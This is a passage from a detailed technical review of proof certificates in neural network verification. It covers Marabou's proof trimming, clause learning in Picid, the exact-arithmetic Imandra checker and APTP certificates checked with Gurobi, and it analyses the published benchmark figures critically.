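An 82 percent cut makes a certificate between five and six times smaller. Dependency analysis by itself reduced proof size by at most 80 percent, on ACAS Xu. It removed between 53 and 69 percent on four of the other benchmarks and 24 percent on MaxLeaky. These results do not support the claim in Isac and colleagues' conclusion that dependency analysis reduced proof size by an order of magnitude on several benchmarks, because a tenfold reduction requires a 90 percent cut.

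Dependency analysis still accounted for most of the reduction. On ACAS Xu it left 59,231 vectors, and greedy minimization removed only about 6,000 more. Greedy minimization helped most on CORA, where it reduced the average from 15,200 vectors to 8,820. The global variant gave almost the same sizes as the greedy one on every benchmark except CORA, where it left 11,550 vectors. Considering the whole certificate therefore brought little benefit, at least with this heuristic.

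These averages cover only the queries that every method solved, so they exclude those that finished only because of trimming. On MaxLeaky, the failure counts imply that at least 145 UNSAT queries finished under every method, but the averages cover only 99. Isac and colleagues do not explain the gap, but one likely reason is that Marabou settled some queries during preprocessing, before it began to record a proof.

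### What trimming costs and saves in time

Verification took longer with greedy minimization on five of the six benchmarks, with increases from 1.7 percent on SafeNLP to 23.9 percent on CORA. It was 1.9 percent faster on MaxLeaky. The increases were small partly because trimming came with new data structures. Isac and colleagues ran a version with these structures but no analysis, and it was slightly faster than the baseline on every benchmark except ACAS Xu.

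Trimming accounts for only part of the faster checking on ACAS Xu. Certificates from the same control version, which uses the new structures, took 46.6 seconds to check, compared with 66.4 for the baseline, although they contained exactly the same number of vectors. Relative to the control version, greedy minimization reduced checking time by 83 percent, close to the 82 percent reduction in size. On SafeNLP, the control version's certificates took 32 percent longer to check than the baseline's, again with the same number of vectors, so checking times can vary a lot for reasons unrelated to size.

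Isac and colleagues suggest that checking time sometimes fell by more than certificate size because the remaining lemmas have sparser vectors. CERSYVE is the clearest case that remains when the control version is the baseline. Its certificates had 69 percent fewer vectors and took 81 percent less time to check.

Whether trimming saves time overall depends on how many queries are UNSAT. On the 121 ACAS Xu queries in the comparison, greedy minimization added about 3,460 seconds of solving and saved about 4,800 seconds of checking, a net saving of less than 4 percent. On Robotics, 2,126 of the 2,340 queries are SAT and so have no certificate to check. Minimization there added roughly 70 seconds of solving and saved about 45 seconds of checking.

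All the CORA queries in the comparison are UNSAT, and checking their certificates took longer than solving the queries. Greedy minimization cut the average time for solving and checking together from 2,911 seconds to 1,849. Dependency analysis alone cut it further, to 1,719, because solving was enough quicker than with greedy minimization to make up for the larger certificates. Greedy minimization could still be worth the extra solving time if several people had to check each certificate, since the verifier trims it only once.

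### Queries that ran out of memory

Without trimming, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries ran out of memory. With dependency analysis alone, none did, but 29 of those 57 ran out of time. The other 28 finished, 25 with an UNSAT answer and 3 with a violation. The table gives the number of queries that ran out of memory, then the number that ran out of time.

| Benchmark | Queries | Baseline | Dependency analysis | Greedy | Global |
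|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 57 / 0 | 0 / 29 | 11 / 21 | 20 / 20 |
| CORA | 189 | 0 / 81 | 0 / 70 | 0 / 67 | 0 / 69 |
| MaxLeaky | 177 | 1 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 3 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 272 / 13 | 231 / 36 | 208 / 54 | 224 / 42 |

On ACAS Xu, greedy minimization produced smaller certificates than dependency analysis but had 11 memory failures, while dependency analysis had none. The global variant had 20. Isac and colleagues do not explain this difference, and their average certificate sizes cannot be used to explain it because they exclude the queries that failed. Dependency analysis, the simplest algorithm, was the best choice on this benchmark for users whose main problem is memory.

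Greedy minimization had the fewest memory failures on SafeNLP, but 208 queries still exceeded their 2-gigabyte limit. That was 64 fewer than without trimming, while timeouts rose by 41 and answers by 23. Trimming leaves the verifier more memory to continue a hard search, but does little to shorten the search.

On CORA, no baseline query ran out of memory, but 81 ran out of time. Greedy minimization reduced the number of timeouts to 67. Isac and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to faster checking, which implies that the five-hour limit covered both solving and checking.

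On MaxLeaky, trimming did not increase the number of queries answered. The baseline answered 175 of the 177 queries, greedy minimization 174, and the other two algorithms 172 each. Trimming requires storing where each lemma came from, which takes extra memory. The control version, which stores this information but deletes nothing, had five memory failures, compared with one for the baseline. Trimming removed only 37 percent of the vectors, which saved too little to offset the extra memory.

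CERSYVE and Robotics showed no difference. One CERSYVE query ran out of memory with every method, and every Robotics query finished.

### Whether the checker verified the lemmas

The checking times would mean much less if the checker had simply accepted the lemmas. The trimming paper lists support for checking lemma proofs as future work, but this refers to a different checker, so it isn't evidence that the timed one skipped them. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* describes the other checker, which Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote in a language designed for proving programs correct. Its published code reads the lemmas from a certificate but does not check them, and Desmartin and colleagues turned off lemma proofs in Marabou for their evaluation.

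The times in the trimming paper come from Marabou's own C++ checker, which almost certainly verified the lemmas' proofs, although the paper does not say so directly. According to the 2022 design by Isac and colleagues, a checker has to confirm every lemma, and the measurements fit this. Trimming leaves all the leaf vectors in place, so a checker that ignored lemmas should have taken about as long after trimming as before. On CORA, removing about 40,000 lemmas per certificate saved 1,367 seconds, or 34 milliseconds per lemma. This is far longer than a program needs to copy a bound, but plausible for combining thousands of equations. Isac and colleagues also say that the time to check a lemma depends on how sparse its vector is, which would hardly matter if the checker did not compute with the vector.

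### Learning clauses from proofs

Dependency analysis can also show that a case split was unnecessary. Suppose the verifier splits on neuron 8 and finds a contradiction in the active half. If the trace from that contradiction never reaches a bound that came from the split, the same vector also rules out the inactive half. Trimming does not use this fact, so the certificate keeps both halves. A verifier that learns clauses can use it to skip the second half during the search.

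Picid derives its clauses with this kind of analysis. Suppose case splits make neurons 2 and 3 inactive in the toy network. The contradiction uses b3 ≤ 0 but no bound that depends on neuron 2's phase, so the learned clause requires only that neuron 3 be active. The slack calculation shows that the contradiction does not need b3 ≤ 0 either. Picid writes out a lemma's proof only after the analysis shows that a contradiction needs the lemma.

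The clauses seem to save more time than they take on UNSAT queries. Isac and colleagues compared Picid with the version of Marabou that writes certificates, using queries that every method solved. Picid averaged 64 seconds to Marabou's 104 on CERSYVE, 19 to 60 on SafeNLP, and 75 to 290 on MNIST_FC, a set of queries on digit classifiers. Picid's times include writing proofs in a more detailed standard format, which Marabou did not have to do. Results on SAT queries were mixed. On MNIST_FC, Picid averaged 845 seconds and Marabou 488.

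Part of this gain probably comes from the SAT solver's search strategy rather than from analysing proofs, because the solver also changes how the verifier chooses its splits and when it restarts the search. In an earlier version of the work, Isac and colleagues tested this on the Robotics queries by replacing the learned clauses with trivial ones, which list every phase fixed so far. A trivial clause rules out little beyond the part of the search that has just failed, but this configuration was still substantially faster than Marabou on UNSAT queries. Clauses from proofs gave the largest improvement of the configurations tested.

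Learned clauses can also be reused from one query to another. If certain phases cannot occur together for any input in a range, they cannot occur together in any part of that range, provided the network is the same and the condition on the output is at least as strict. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues used this in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) to speed up series of related queries in Marabou. When they searched for the largest change to an image that a network could tolerate, the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speedup. The speedup was 1.92-fold on queries about spacecraft docking that Marabou had to divide into smaller input ranges. In a third task, finding which parts of an image determine a network's answer, the final results hardly changed.

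Elsaleh and colleagues took their clauses from the list of case splits leading to each contradiction, without analysing proofs. They did not test shorter clauses derived from proof vectors, which would rule out more of the search space and might give larger speedups. A certificate for a later query would have to include proofs of any reused clauses, so faster solving would not necessarily make the certificate smaller.

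## What it costs to check with exact arithmetic in a proven checker

Marabou's floating-point checker can make rounding errors just as the verifier can, and nobody has proved its C++ code correct. Desmartin and colleagues addressed both problems with a checker written in Imandra, a functional programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Their checker computes with exact fractions, and they proved that it never accepts a certificate for a query that has a solution. But it is much slower, taking about 25 seconds on average on small certificates, where Marabou's checker took 0.03 seconds or less.

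The proof shows that a valid vector at a leaf rules out every solution there, and that the two halves of a case split cover every solution of the node above. Desmartin and colleagues proved this once for all certificates, so the checker does no theorem proving when it runs. In *Imarabou*, the released software, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) tell users never to check a certificate in the mode that Imandra uses for reasoning about code. The proof slows the checker only through the choice of data structures. Imandra comes with proven facts about lists, whose simple recursive structure suits proofs by induction, so the checker stores its vectors as lists even though other structures can be faster.

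### Leaves, splits and lemmas

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) describes the first Imandra version as work in progress. Like Marabou's own checker, it could check case splits, leaves and lemmas. It also had a faster mode that accepted every lemma without checking it, so a false lemma could make it accept a false certificate. The team had proved some facts of linear algebra about the code, but had not yet proved the whole checker correct.

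The 2025 version has the full proof but checks only splits and leaves. It never uses the lemmas' bounds, so it would reject a certificate in which a leaf depended on a lemma. Rejecting such a certificate is safe, but it is why Desmartin and colleagues ran Marabou without lemmas. They have written Imandra code to check lemmas and say the next step is to prove it correct.

### The 2025 measurements

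Desmartin and colleagues used two sets of queries in their evaluation. One concerns a network with 137 ReLU neurons that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and the other concerns a robot controller with 32 ReLU neurons. They chose these because the sets include many UNSAT queries that Marabou can solve quickly. They tested only certificates smaller than 5 megabytes.

| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
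|---|---|---|
| Certificates Marabou produced | 293 | 213 |
| Certificates under 5 MB | 276 | 180 |
| Accepted by both checkers | 276 | 180 |
| Average solving time (s) | 5.40 | 5.62 |
| Average time, Marabou's checker (s) | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Average time, Imandra checker (s) | 24.64 | 26.72 |

Desmartin and colleagues report a slowdown of 4.56 to 4.76 times, which is the Imandra checker's time divided by the solving time. Solving and checking together took 5.6 to 5.7 times as long with the Imandra checker as with Marabou's. Checking alone took about 900 times as long on the robot queries and about 8,000 times as long on the collision queries. The second ratio could be anywhere from 7,000 to 10,000 because Marabou's checking time is given to only one significant digit.

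Comparing checking time with solving time may also favor the checker. Marabou usually needs more case splits without lemmas, so it may have taken longer than usual to solve these queries.

The 5-megabyte limit excluded the 50 largest of the 506 certificates. Desmartin and colleagues do not explain why they chose that limit, and they report neither individual file sizes nor how much memory the checker used. Readers therefore cannot tell from the evaluation whether the checker would have finished on those 50.

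They suggest that the checker's time may be proportional to the solving time regardless of network size, although they say this needs more investigation. The two averages are not enough to test this, because the solving times were almost the same and a roughly constant time per certificate would fit equally well. Marabou's checker took ten times as long on the robot certificates as on the collision ones, but the Imandra checker took only 8 percent longer. The Imandra checker's time must therefore depend largely on something that matters much less in Marabou's C++ checker.

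Both checkers accepted every certificate, so exact arithmetic never changed the verdict in the experiment. In 2023, Desmartin and colleagues had planned to look for certificates that the exact checker accepts but the C++ checker wrongly rejects because of rounding.

### How the fractions get longer

A standard floating-point number takes eight bytes, and a processor can add or multiply two of them in one instruction. Exact fractions have no fixed length and can grow with each addition. For example, adding 1/3 and 1/7 gives 10/21, and adding 1/11, 1/13 and 1/17 in turn gives 131/231, 1934/3003 and 35881/51051. Imandra does this arithmetic with Zarith, an OCaml library for large integers and fractions, which must also check each result for common factors to keep it in lowest terms.

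The numbers in a certificate are easier to add than fractions with unrelated denominators. They start out as floating-point numbers, so their denominators are powers of two, or powers of ten if the file gives them as decimals, and the sum of two of them needs only the larger denominator. Multiplication still adds digits. At a leaf, the checker multiplies entries of the proof vector by coefficients of the equations and then by bounds. If two of these products are 0.37 × 0.83 × 1.9 = 0.58349 and 0.0041 × 0.59 × 0.7 = 0.0016933, their sum is 0.5851833, which has seven significant digits, although none of the six factors has more than two.

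A floating-point number has about 16 significant digits, so an exact product of three can have about 48, and a sum of such products can have more. The numbers do not keep growing from leaf to leaf, because the checker starts each leaf from the numbers in the certificate. Lemmas do not cause such growth either. The 2023 prototype confirmed that a lemma's vector proves the stated bound, then continued with the stated value instead of the longer fraction it had just computed. By contrast, exact fractions can keep getting longer in a simplex solver, because each step uses the results of earlier steps.

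Exact numbers also take more memory. On a 64-bit machine, each cell of an OCaml list takes 24 bytes and a fraction takes at least another 24, so a vector stored as a list of fractions needs about six times as much memory as an array of floating-point numbers.

### Lists compared with sparse vectors

Desmartin and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to exact arithmetic and lists, but did not measure the two separately in 2025. To reach the 300th entry of a list, a program has to step through the 299 before it. The prototype could also use sparse vectors, which store the nonzero entries in a search tree and can reach any of them in a few steps, so its results give some idea of how much of the slowdown comes from each cause. The table shows the times in seconds that Desmartin and colleagues measured for both versions on certificates for five ACAS Xu queries, with and without checking the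 lemmas.

| Network and property | C++, lemmas checked | Lists, lemmas checked | Lists, lemmas trusted | Sparse, lemmas checked | Sparse, lemmas trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(2,9), p3 | 5.1 | 878 | 167 | 4,785 | 15 |
| N(2,9), p4 | 5.7 | 1,020 | 207 | 8,818 | 11 |
| N(3,7), p3 | 10.6 | 1,494 | 300 | 1,639 | 25 |
| N(5,7), p3 | 2.6 | 311 | 58 | 12,276 | 50 |
| N(5,9), p3 | 15.1 | 2,210 | 425 | 6,265 | 31 |

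With lists and full checking, the prototype was 121 to 180 times slower than the C++ checker. Checking lemmas took about 80 percent of its time on every query. Without checking the lemmas, the prototype ran 11 to 18 times faster with sparse vectors than with lists on four of the five queries, although both versions used exact fractions. Part of that gain probably comes from skipping arithmetic on zeros, so the slowdown from lists can't be fully separated from the slowdown from fractions.

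With sparse vectors and no lemma checking, the prototype took only two to three times as long as the C++ checker on those four queries, but the C++ checker was also checking lemmas. If lemmas took up 80 percent of the C++ checker's time too, the prototype was 10 to 15 times slower at the same work. On this rough estimate, exact arithmetic and the change of language together slow checking by a factor of 10 to 15, and using lists instead of sparse vectors slows it by about the same factor again.

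When the prototype checked lemmas, sparse vectors were slower than lists on all five queries. On N(5,7) they took almost three and a half hours, compared with five minutes for lists. Desmartin and colleagues state the opposite in their closing remark on the table, but elsewhere in the same appendix they name lists as the fastest option for full checking. They suspected inefficient code in one of the sparse configurations, so the slow results may not be representative of sparse vectors in general.

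The gap between the Imandra and C++ checkers was much wider in 2025 than in 2023, even though the new version did not check lemmas. The way it handles bounds may be one reason. The prototype went through the combined equation once and looked up one bound for each variable. The 2025 version turns every bound into an inequality with a coefficient for each variable in the query, because Imandra could automate more of the proof in that form. The collision network has at least 411 variables, three per neuron, each with an upper and a lower bound. Written out in full, these inequalities have about 338,000 coefficients, nearly all of them zero. The robot network has at least 96 variables, which gives only about 18,000 coefficients. If the checker builds these lists at every leaf, checking a leaf takes far more work in a collision certificate than in a robot certificate. This could explain why the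 Imandra checker's average times for the two networks were so close, even though the C++ checker's differed tenfold.

### Reading the certificate file

Marabou's built-in checker can use the certificate already in memory. The Imandra checker has to read a JSON text file and rebuild the tree from it. It compares each ReLU split with the constraints in the query twice, once while reading the file and again when checking the tree.

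Desmartin and colleagues do not report how long parsing takes or whether their checking times include it. An ordinary JSON parser can read tens of megabytes per second, so a file under 5 megabytes should take well under a second. Parsing is therefore unlikely to explain much of the 25 seconds, unless their parser is unusually slow.

It would matter more for larger certificates. A number written in full precision takes about 20 characters, compared with eight bytes in binary. The average untrimmed ACAS Xu certificate is about 1.5 gigabytes in binary, and could take up to 3.7 gigabytes as text and almost 9 gigabytes as lists of fractions. The real figures would be lower because a zero takes only two characters in the file, and the checker could store one copy of zero in memory and reuse it. But even after greedy minimization, the average certificate in binary would be about fifty times the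 size limit in the 2025 evaluation.

### Exact checking of larger certificates

Exact checking with the prototype took about 150 times as long as Marabou's checker. At that ratio, the average ACAS Xu certificate would take nearly three hours to check without trimming and about 20 minutes after greedy minimization. Trimming therefore saves much more time when the checker is slow, even if it adds a little to the solving time.

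Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Picid*, argue that verifiers relying on the proven checker are restricted to small networks because it doesn't support basic optimizations. They instead used Carcara, which computes with exact numbers but has no proof of correctness. They allowed 64 gigabytes of memory for checking, twice as much as for solving. On Marabou's ACAS Xu certificates, checking with Carcara took slightly less time than solving, whereas the Imandra checker took more than four times as long as solving on much easier queries. The comparison is only approximate because the certificates were in different formats and Carcara's included lemmas, but it suggests that exact arithmetic accounts for only part of the Imandra checker's slowness.

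Some proven checkers for SAT solvers are about as fast as unproven ones, so a checker doesn't have to be slow to be proven correct. Desmartin and colleagues expect that replacing lists with maps, the structure behind the prototype's sparse vectors, could make their checker much faster. The prototype's results support this for leaves, but the same change made checking lemmas up to 39 times slower, and the checker will need lemmas for larger networks.

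## Certificates that list only the case splits and leave the rest to the checker

A Marabou certificate consists mostly of proof vectors, and checking it is mostly arithmetic on those vectors. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025) describes a format called APTP, for activation pattern tree proof. An activation pattern states which neurons are active and which are inactive. An APTP certificate lists only the neurons that the verifier split on, so the checker has to find the contradiction at each leaf itself.

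Duong and colleagues added APTP output to two of the strongest verifiers, α,β-CROWN and their own NeuralSAT. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN came first and NeuralSAT fourth. Marabou did not take part.

### A certificate with four leaves

The draft of *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* gives an example with two inputs, four ReLU neurons and two outputs. The property is that the first output exceeds the second whenever x1 is between −2 and 2 and x2 is between −1 and 1. The verifier first splits on neuron 4 and finds the inactive half impossible. In the active half it splits on neuron 2, and where neuron 2 is also active it splits on neuron 1. This produces four leaves, and the certificate has one line for each:

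| Leaf | Line in the certificate | Meaning | Activation patterns covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `(and (< N_4 0))` | Neuron 4 is inactive | 8 |
| B | `(and (< N_2 0) (>= N_4 0))` | Neuron 4 is active, neuron 2 inactive | 4 |
| C | `(and (>= N_2 0) (>= N_1 0) (>= N_4 0))` | Neurons 4, 2 and 1 are active | 2 |
| D | `(and (>= N_2 0) (< N_1 0) (>= N_4 0))` | Neurons 4 and 2 are active, neuron 1 inactive | 2 |

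N_4 is the input to neuron 4. An `or` joins the four lines, and the rest of the file declares the variables, the input range and the negated property. The weights are not included because the checker reads them from the network's own file.

Four neurons have 16 activation patterns, and the leaves cover all of them. The checker has to confirm this before it checks any leaf. Otherwise a faulty verifier could omit a leaf it had failed to rule out, and every remaining line would still pass.

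NeuralSAT's certificates average 95 sub-proofs. If each sub-proof is a leaf and each condition takes about 14 characters, the list of leaves in an average certificate takes between 10 and 65 kilobytes, depending on how balanced the tree is. A single proof vector in Marabou's encoding would take about 49 kilobytes for the largest fully connected network in the experiments, which has 3,072 neurons. The lines that declare the variables could easily take up more space than the leaves.

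### What the verifier no longer has to record

To write an APTP certificate, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT only have to save each partial activation pattern they rule out during the search. Duong and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal.

An APTP certificate also leaves out the verifier's bounds, so it doesn't matter how the verifier computed them. Marabou's developers had to switch off the components whose bounds could not be justified with vectors. α,β-CROWN improves its bounds by gradient ascent, adds cutting planes (extra constraints that tighten an approximation), and can run in 32-bit arithmetic on a graphics processor. A vector-based certificate would have to justify the resulting bounds.

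These certificates require the verifier to split on neurons. For networks with few inputs, dividing the input range is often faster, but it produces no tree of neuron phases to record. For some small networks, α,β-CROWN can use a mixed-integer solver, which does its own splitting internally. An APTP certificate for such a run would have a single leaf, and the checker would have to solve the whole query again.

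Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) show in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* how NeuralSAT uses learned clauses to skip branches that an ordinary search would visit. But an APTP tree must include both halves of every split, so a skipped branch still needs a leaf. The checker has to rule out that branch without the clause that let NeuralSAT skip it.

### The problem at each leaf

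The checker, APTPchecker, builds constraints from the network, the input range and the negated property. For each leaf, it adds the phases the certificate lists for that leaf and passes the result to Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver. If Gurobi finds no solution at any leaf, the checker accepts the certificate.

At leaf A, neuron 4 is inactive, so the checker adds the constraint 0.6·f1 + 0.9·f2 − 0.1 ≤ 0, where the left side is the neuron's input and f1 and f2 are the outputs of neurons 1 and 2. The certificate does not give the phases of neurons 1, 2 and 3, so the solver has to consider both phases of each.

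It does this with a variable p for each undecided neuron, which must be 0 or 1. Suppose that a neuron's input b is always between −3 and 5. The constraints on its output f are then

- f ≥ b and f ≥ 0
- f ≤ 5·p
- f ≤ b + 3·(1 − p)

If p = 0, the output must be 0 and the input cannot be positive, so the neuron is inactive. If p = 1, the output equals the input and the neuron is active. These constraints describe a ReLU exactly only if p is a whole number. If p could be 3/8, they would allow an output of 1.875 for an input of 0.

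A mixed-integer linear program has both ordinary variables and variables that must be whole numbers, and solving one is NP-hard in general. Solvers typically start by allowing fractions, then split on the variables that must be whole numbers. Gurobi may therefore continue the case splits below a leaf of the certificate, doing work that the verifier avoided or did in another way. If the certificate fixes every neuron's phase, only a linear program remains, which is much easier to solve. The draft describes the leaf problems as linear programs of this kind in its correctness argument, but in the experiments they typically had hundreds of undecided neurons.

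An APTP certificate is therefore closer to a set of hints than to a proof in the complexity-theory sense, which must be checkable in time polynomial in the size of the proof and the query. That is why the files can be so small without implying that NP equals coNP. The checker still has to do the hard computation, and it may not finish even when the file is short.

Solving each leaf afresh can turn a failed check into a possible counterexample. If Gurobi finds a solution at an APTP leaf, the solution includes values for the network's inputs, and running the network on those values shows whether they are a real counterexample. When Marabou's checker rejected a leaf, Isac and colleagues needed another solver to find out whether the leaf was impossible.

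### Trust in Gurobi

Gurobi works in floating-point arithmetic and its source code is not public, so APTPchecker does not remove the risk of rounding errors. If Gurobi wrongly reports that a leaf has no solution, the checker can accept a false certificate. Duong and colleagues say that using several solvers could guard against this, and point out that other proof checkers also rely on a few external tools.

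However, the verifier may use the same tool. Ladner and colleagues list a Gurobi licence as a requirement for NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, although α,β-CROWN needs it only for certain benchmarks. An error in Gurobi could then affect the original answer and its check in the same way, just as a bug in a shared library affected both verifiers in the SoundnessBench experiments.

The checker also has to compute the limits on each neuron's input, such as −3 and 5 in the example, because the certificate doesn't contain them. If it computed an upper limit of 4 for a neuron whose input can reach 5, the constraints would exclude some real behaviour of the network, possibly including a violation. Users therefore have to trust the code that computes these limits.

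APTPchecker itself has about 800 lines of Python, 200 of them for optimizations. Duong and colleagues argue mathematically that the algorithm is correct, and they tested the code with CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a program. For this test, they removed the optimizations and replaced Gurobi with a simple stand-in, which left about 100 lines. CrossHair confirmed 58 paths before reaching its time limit and returned "unknown" overall. This is much weaker evidence than the proof for the Imandra checker.

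A formally verified checker for mixed-integer results could reduce the need to trust Gurobi. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists one, cake_vipr. But the solver would have to output a proof for every leaf in a format that cake_vipr can read. Storing those proofs would add back much of what APTP leaves out, so the complete certificate might no longer be small.

### Fixing neurons, testing parents and using more cores

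The most effective of APTPchecker's three optimizations is to look for neurons that stay in one phase over the whole input range. The checker first estimates the range of each neuron's input. If the estimate runs from −0.2 to 3, the phase is undecided, so the checker uses the solver to find the smallest value the input can take. If that value is 0.1, the neuron is always active, and the checker can replace its whole-number variable with an ordinary equation. The method comes from NeuralSAT, for which Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*.

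In the second optimization, the checker tests whether a leaf's parent is already impossible. In the four-leaf example, suppose the checker has ruled out leaf C, where neurons 4, 2 and 1 are active. It then drops the assumption about neuron 1 and solves the problem again. If there is still no solution, leaf D is impossible too, and the checker can skip it. It can then drop the assumption about neuron 2 as well, and skip leaf B if there is still no solution.

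This often works because verifiers use fast approximations and may split more than an exact solver needs to. Skipping a single leaf saves no solver runs, since testing its parent also takes one, but climbing further can save many. In a full subtree with 32 leaves, the checker could go from one leaf to the top in six runs instead of 32, if every test succeeded. But each step up leaves another neuron undecided, so the problems tend to get harder, and a failed test wastes time.

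The third optimization is to check leaves in parallel, which is easy because no leaf depends on another. Each line of the certificate repeats the full path from the root to allow this.

Duong and colleagues found that testing parent problems increased the number of problems the checker finished within the time limit by 5 percent, fixing stable neurons by 36 percent, and the two together by 46 percent. With both, the checker finished 363 problems, which implies about 249 with neither, 261 with parent tests alone and 338 with neuron fixing alone. Parent tests therefore added about 25 problems when the checker also fixed stable neurons, but only about 12 when it didn't, probably because a parent problem is faster to solve when it has fewer undecided neurons. Duong and colleagues did not report the effect of parallel checking separately.

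### The experiment on 400 problems

The experiment used 16 image classification networks, with 25 problems per network. Each problem was to determine whether small changes to an image could change its classification. The 1,000-second limit covered solving, writing the certificate and checking it.

| | Convolutional networks | Fully connected networks |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 8 | 8 |
| ReLU neurons per network | 320 to 3,920 | 64 to 3,072 |
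| Parameters per network | 41,000 to 180,000 | 27,000 to 1.7 million |
| Problems | 200 | 200 |
| Finished by NeuralSAT and APTPchecker | 177 | 186 |
| Finished by Marabou and its checker | 1 | 69 |

In total, NeuralSAT and APTPchecker finished 363 problems, or 91 percent, and Marabou and its checker finished 70, or 18 percent.

Duong and colleagues dropped ACAS Xu from the original benchmark suite because verifiers can solve its queries without splitting on neurons. They also dropped the residual networks because APTPchecker did not support them, which they describe as an engineering limitation and not a flaw in the method. Leaving out ACAS Xu makes the results harder to compare with earlier work, since most measurements of Marabou's certificates come from those networks.

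The choice of problems may also have favoured NeuralSAT. Duong and colleagues sampled properties at random until they had 25 UNSAT ones for each network. They needed a verifier to prove that each property was UNSAT, and at least one of their configurations of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN solved all 400 problems. If they selected the problems with one of these, they excluded any that it could not solve, but not those that were too hard for Marabou.

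They also tested APTPchecker with two configurations each of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. Each configuration solved between 337 and 400 problems, and APTPchecker confirmed between 93.7 and 99.4 percent of the certificates. These percentages fit 375 certificates out of 400 and 335 out of 337, in which case the configuration with the lower percentage had 40 more confirmed answers. A stronger verifier solves more of the hard problems, and APTPchecker must then check their certificates too, in what remains of the 1,000 seconds.

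### Tree size and leaf difficulty

Most of the proof trees in the main experiment had fewer than 2,000 leaves, but 17 were larger, and the largest had more than 10,000. Some of the smaller trees also went unchecked because their leaf problems were too hard. With fixed neurons and parent tests, the number of sub-proofs fell below 1,000 on every problem. The most common number of undecided neurons in a leaf problem fell from about 400 to about 100.

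The draft also compares the certificates from the best configuration of each verifier.

| Verifier | Sub-proofs, mean | Sub-proofs, median | Undecided neurons, mean | Undecided neurons, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 95 | 36 | 601 | 545 |
| α,β-CROWN | 230 | 180 | 414 | 179 |

The mean of 95 cannot come from the same trees as the main experiment. Sixteen trees with at least 2,000 leaves and one with 10,000 would alone bring the average over 400 problems to at least 105. The table covers NeuralSAT with its own neuron fixing switched on, which probably made the trees much smaller.

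Duong and colleagues interpret the table as showing a trade-off, in which NeuralSAT produces small trees with hard leaves and α,β-CROWN produces larger trees with easier ones. They suggest that developers could use the fastest verifier while working on a network, then switch to a strategy that makes checking easier once all the properties hold. For example, NeuralSAT could make more splits, which would give the checker more leaves to solve in parallel, each of them easier.

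The trade-off is plausible, but extra splits can explain only part of the difference in the table. In a balanced tree, going from 95 leaves to 230 adds one or two splits to each path, and each split fixes one neuron. The medians differ by 366 neurons, more than the total number of splits in a tree with 230 leaves. A split can also force other neurons into one phase, but APTPchecker checks for fixed neurons only once, over the whole input range, so it would not detect this at individual leaves.

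The two verifiers may instead have solved different queries. If NeuralSAT solved more queries on large networks, its leaves would have more undecided neurons on average, even if both verifiers built identical trees for the same query. The draft's charts of leaf difficulty count individual leaf problems, so the averages may also give more weight to networks with many leaves. A comparison on the same queries, with each query weighted equally, would better show how much the choice of verifier affects the checker's work.

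### How much of the gap comes from the checkers

The counts of 363 and 70 problems each come from a verifier paired with a checker, and the verifiers probably account for most of the difference. A checker can start only after its verifier finishes, so Marabou's checker could be the main cause only if Marabou had solved most of the other 330 problems and then run out of time while checking them.

Other measurements make this unlikely. Isac and colleagues tested Marabou on MNIST_FC, one of the benchmarks from which Duong and colleagues took their fully connected networks. On the UNSAT queries that Marabou and both versions of Picid solved, Marabou averaged 336 seconds for solving, and Carcara took 37 seconds to check its certificates. Marabou left 337 of the 540 queries unsolved with a limit of 90 minutes per query. Slow checking can still matter on some networks, as it did for Marabou's untrimmed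 certificates on CORA.

Duong's conference slides for *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* contain a fairer test of the checkers. Duong and colleagues added APTP output to Marabou as well, and ran both checkers on 54 problems that Marabou had solved. The times are in seconds:

| Checker | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's checker | 4 | 204 | 785 |
| APTPchecker | 3 | 9 | 38 |

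The slides label the mean as the median and vice versa, which must be a mistake. If the median of the 54 times were 204 seconds, at least half of them would be that long or longer, so the mean could not be 4 seconds.

The two checkers took about the same time on a typical problem. On the hardest problems, APTPchecker was about 20 times faster, even though it had to solve a new problem at each leaf while Marabou's checker only had to combine equations. One possible reason is that Marabou's certificates contain many lemmas, each with a vector to check, while APTPchecker checks only the leaves and can skip some of them.

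The number of processor cores may also have contributed to the speedup, since the machine in the draft had 64. If APTPchecker used all of them for 9 seconds, it used 576 seconds of processor time, more than the 204 seconds that Marabou's checker would have needed on a single core. The speedup would still be useful to anyone with such a machine, but it would not show that solving the leaves again takes less work than checking vectors.

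It is also unclear which of Marabou's checkers the comparison used. The draft refers to "Marabou and its proof checker", but cites the 2023 paper by Desmartin and colleagues on the Imandra prototype as the only earlier work on checkers. Depending on its settings, that prototype could be more than a hundred times slower than Marabou's own C++ checker. If Duong and colleagues used it, much of the 20-fold speedup could come from Gurobi using floating-point instead of exact arithmetic.

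Isac and colleagues wanted to compare Picid with NeuralSAT but could not generate and check NeuralSAT's certificates because of technical problems. They expect NeuralSAT to be faster but to produce "far less detailed" proofs, which would need more work before anyone could translate them into a standard format.

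## Proposals for smaller certificates: sparse vectors, abstraction and recomputed bounds

APTP certificates are small because the checker solves a new problem at every leaf. Other proposals try to shrink certificates with less work for the checker. They use fewer constraints in each contradiction (sparse vectors), prove the property on a smaller network (abstraction), discard information about some neurons, or have the checker recompute bounds. The evidence for the first two consists of small worked examples. Researchers have tested the other two on standard image data, but neither experiment measured how much smaller a complete certificate became.

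### How many constraints a contradiction needs

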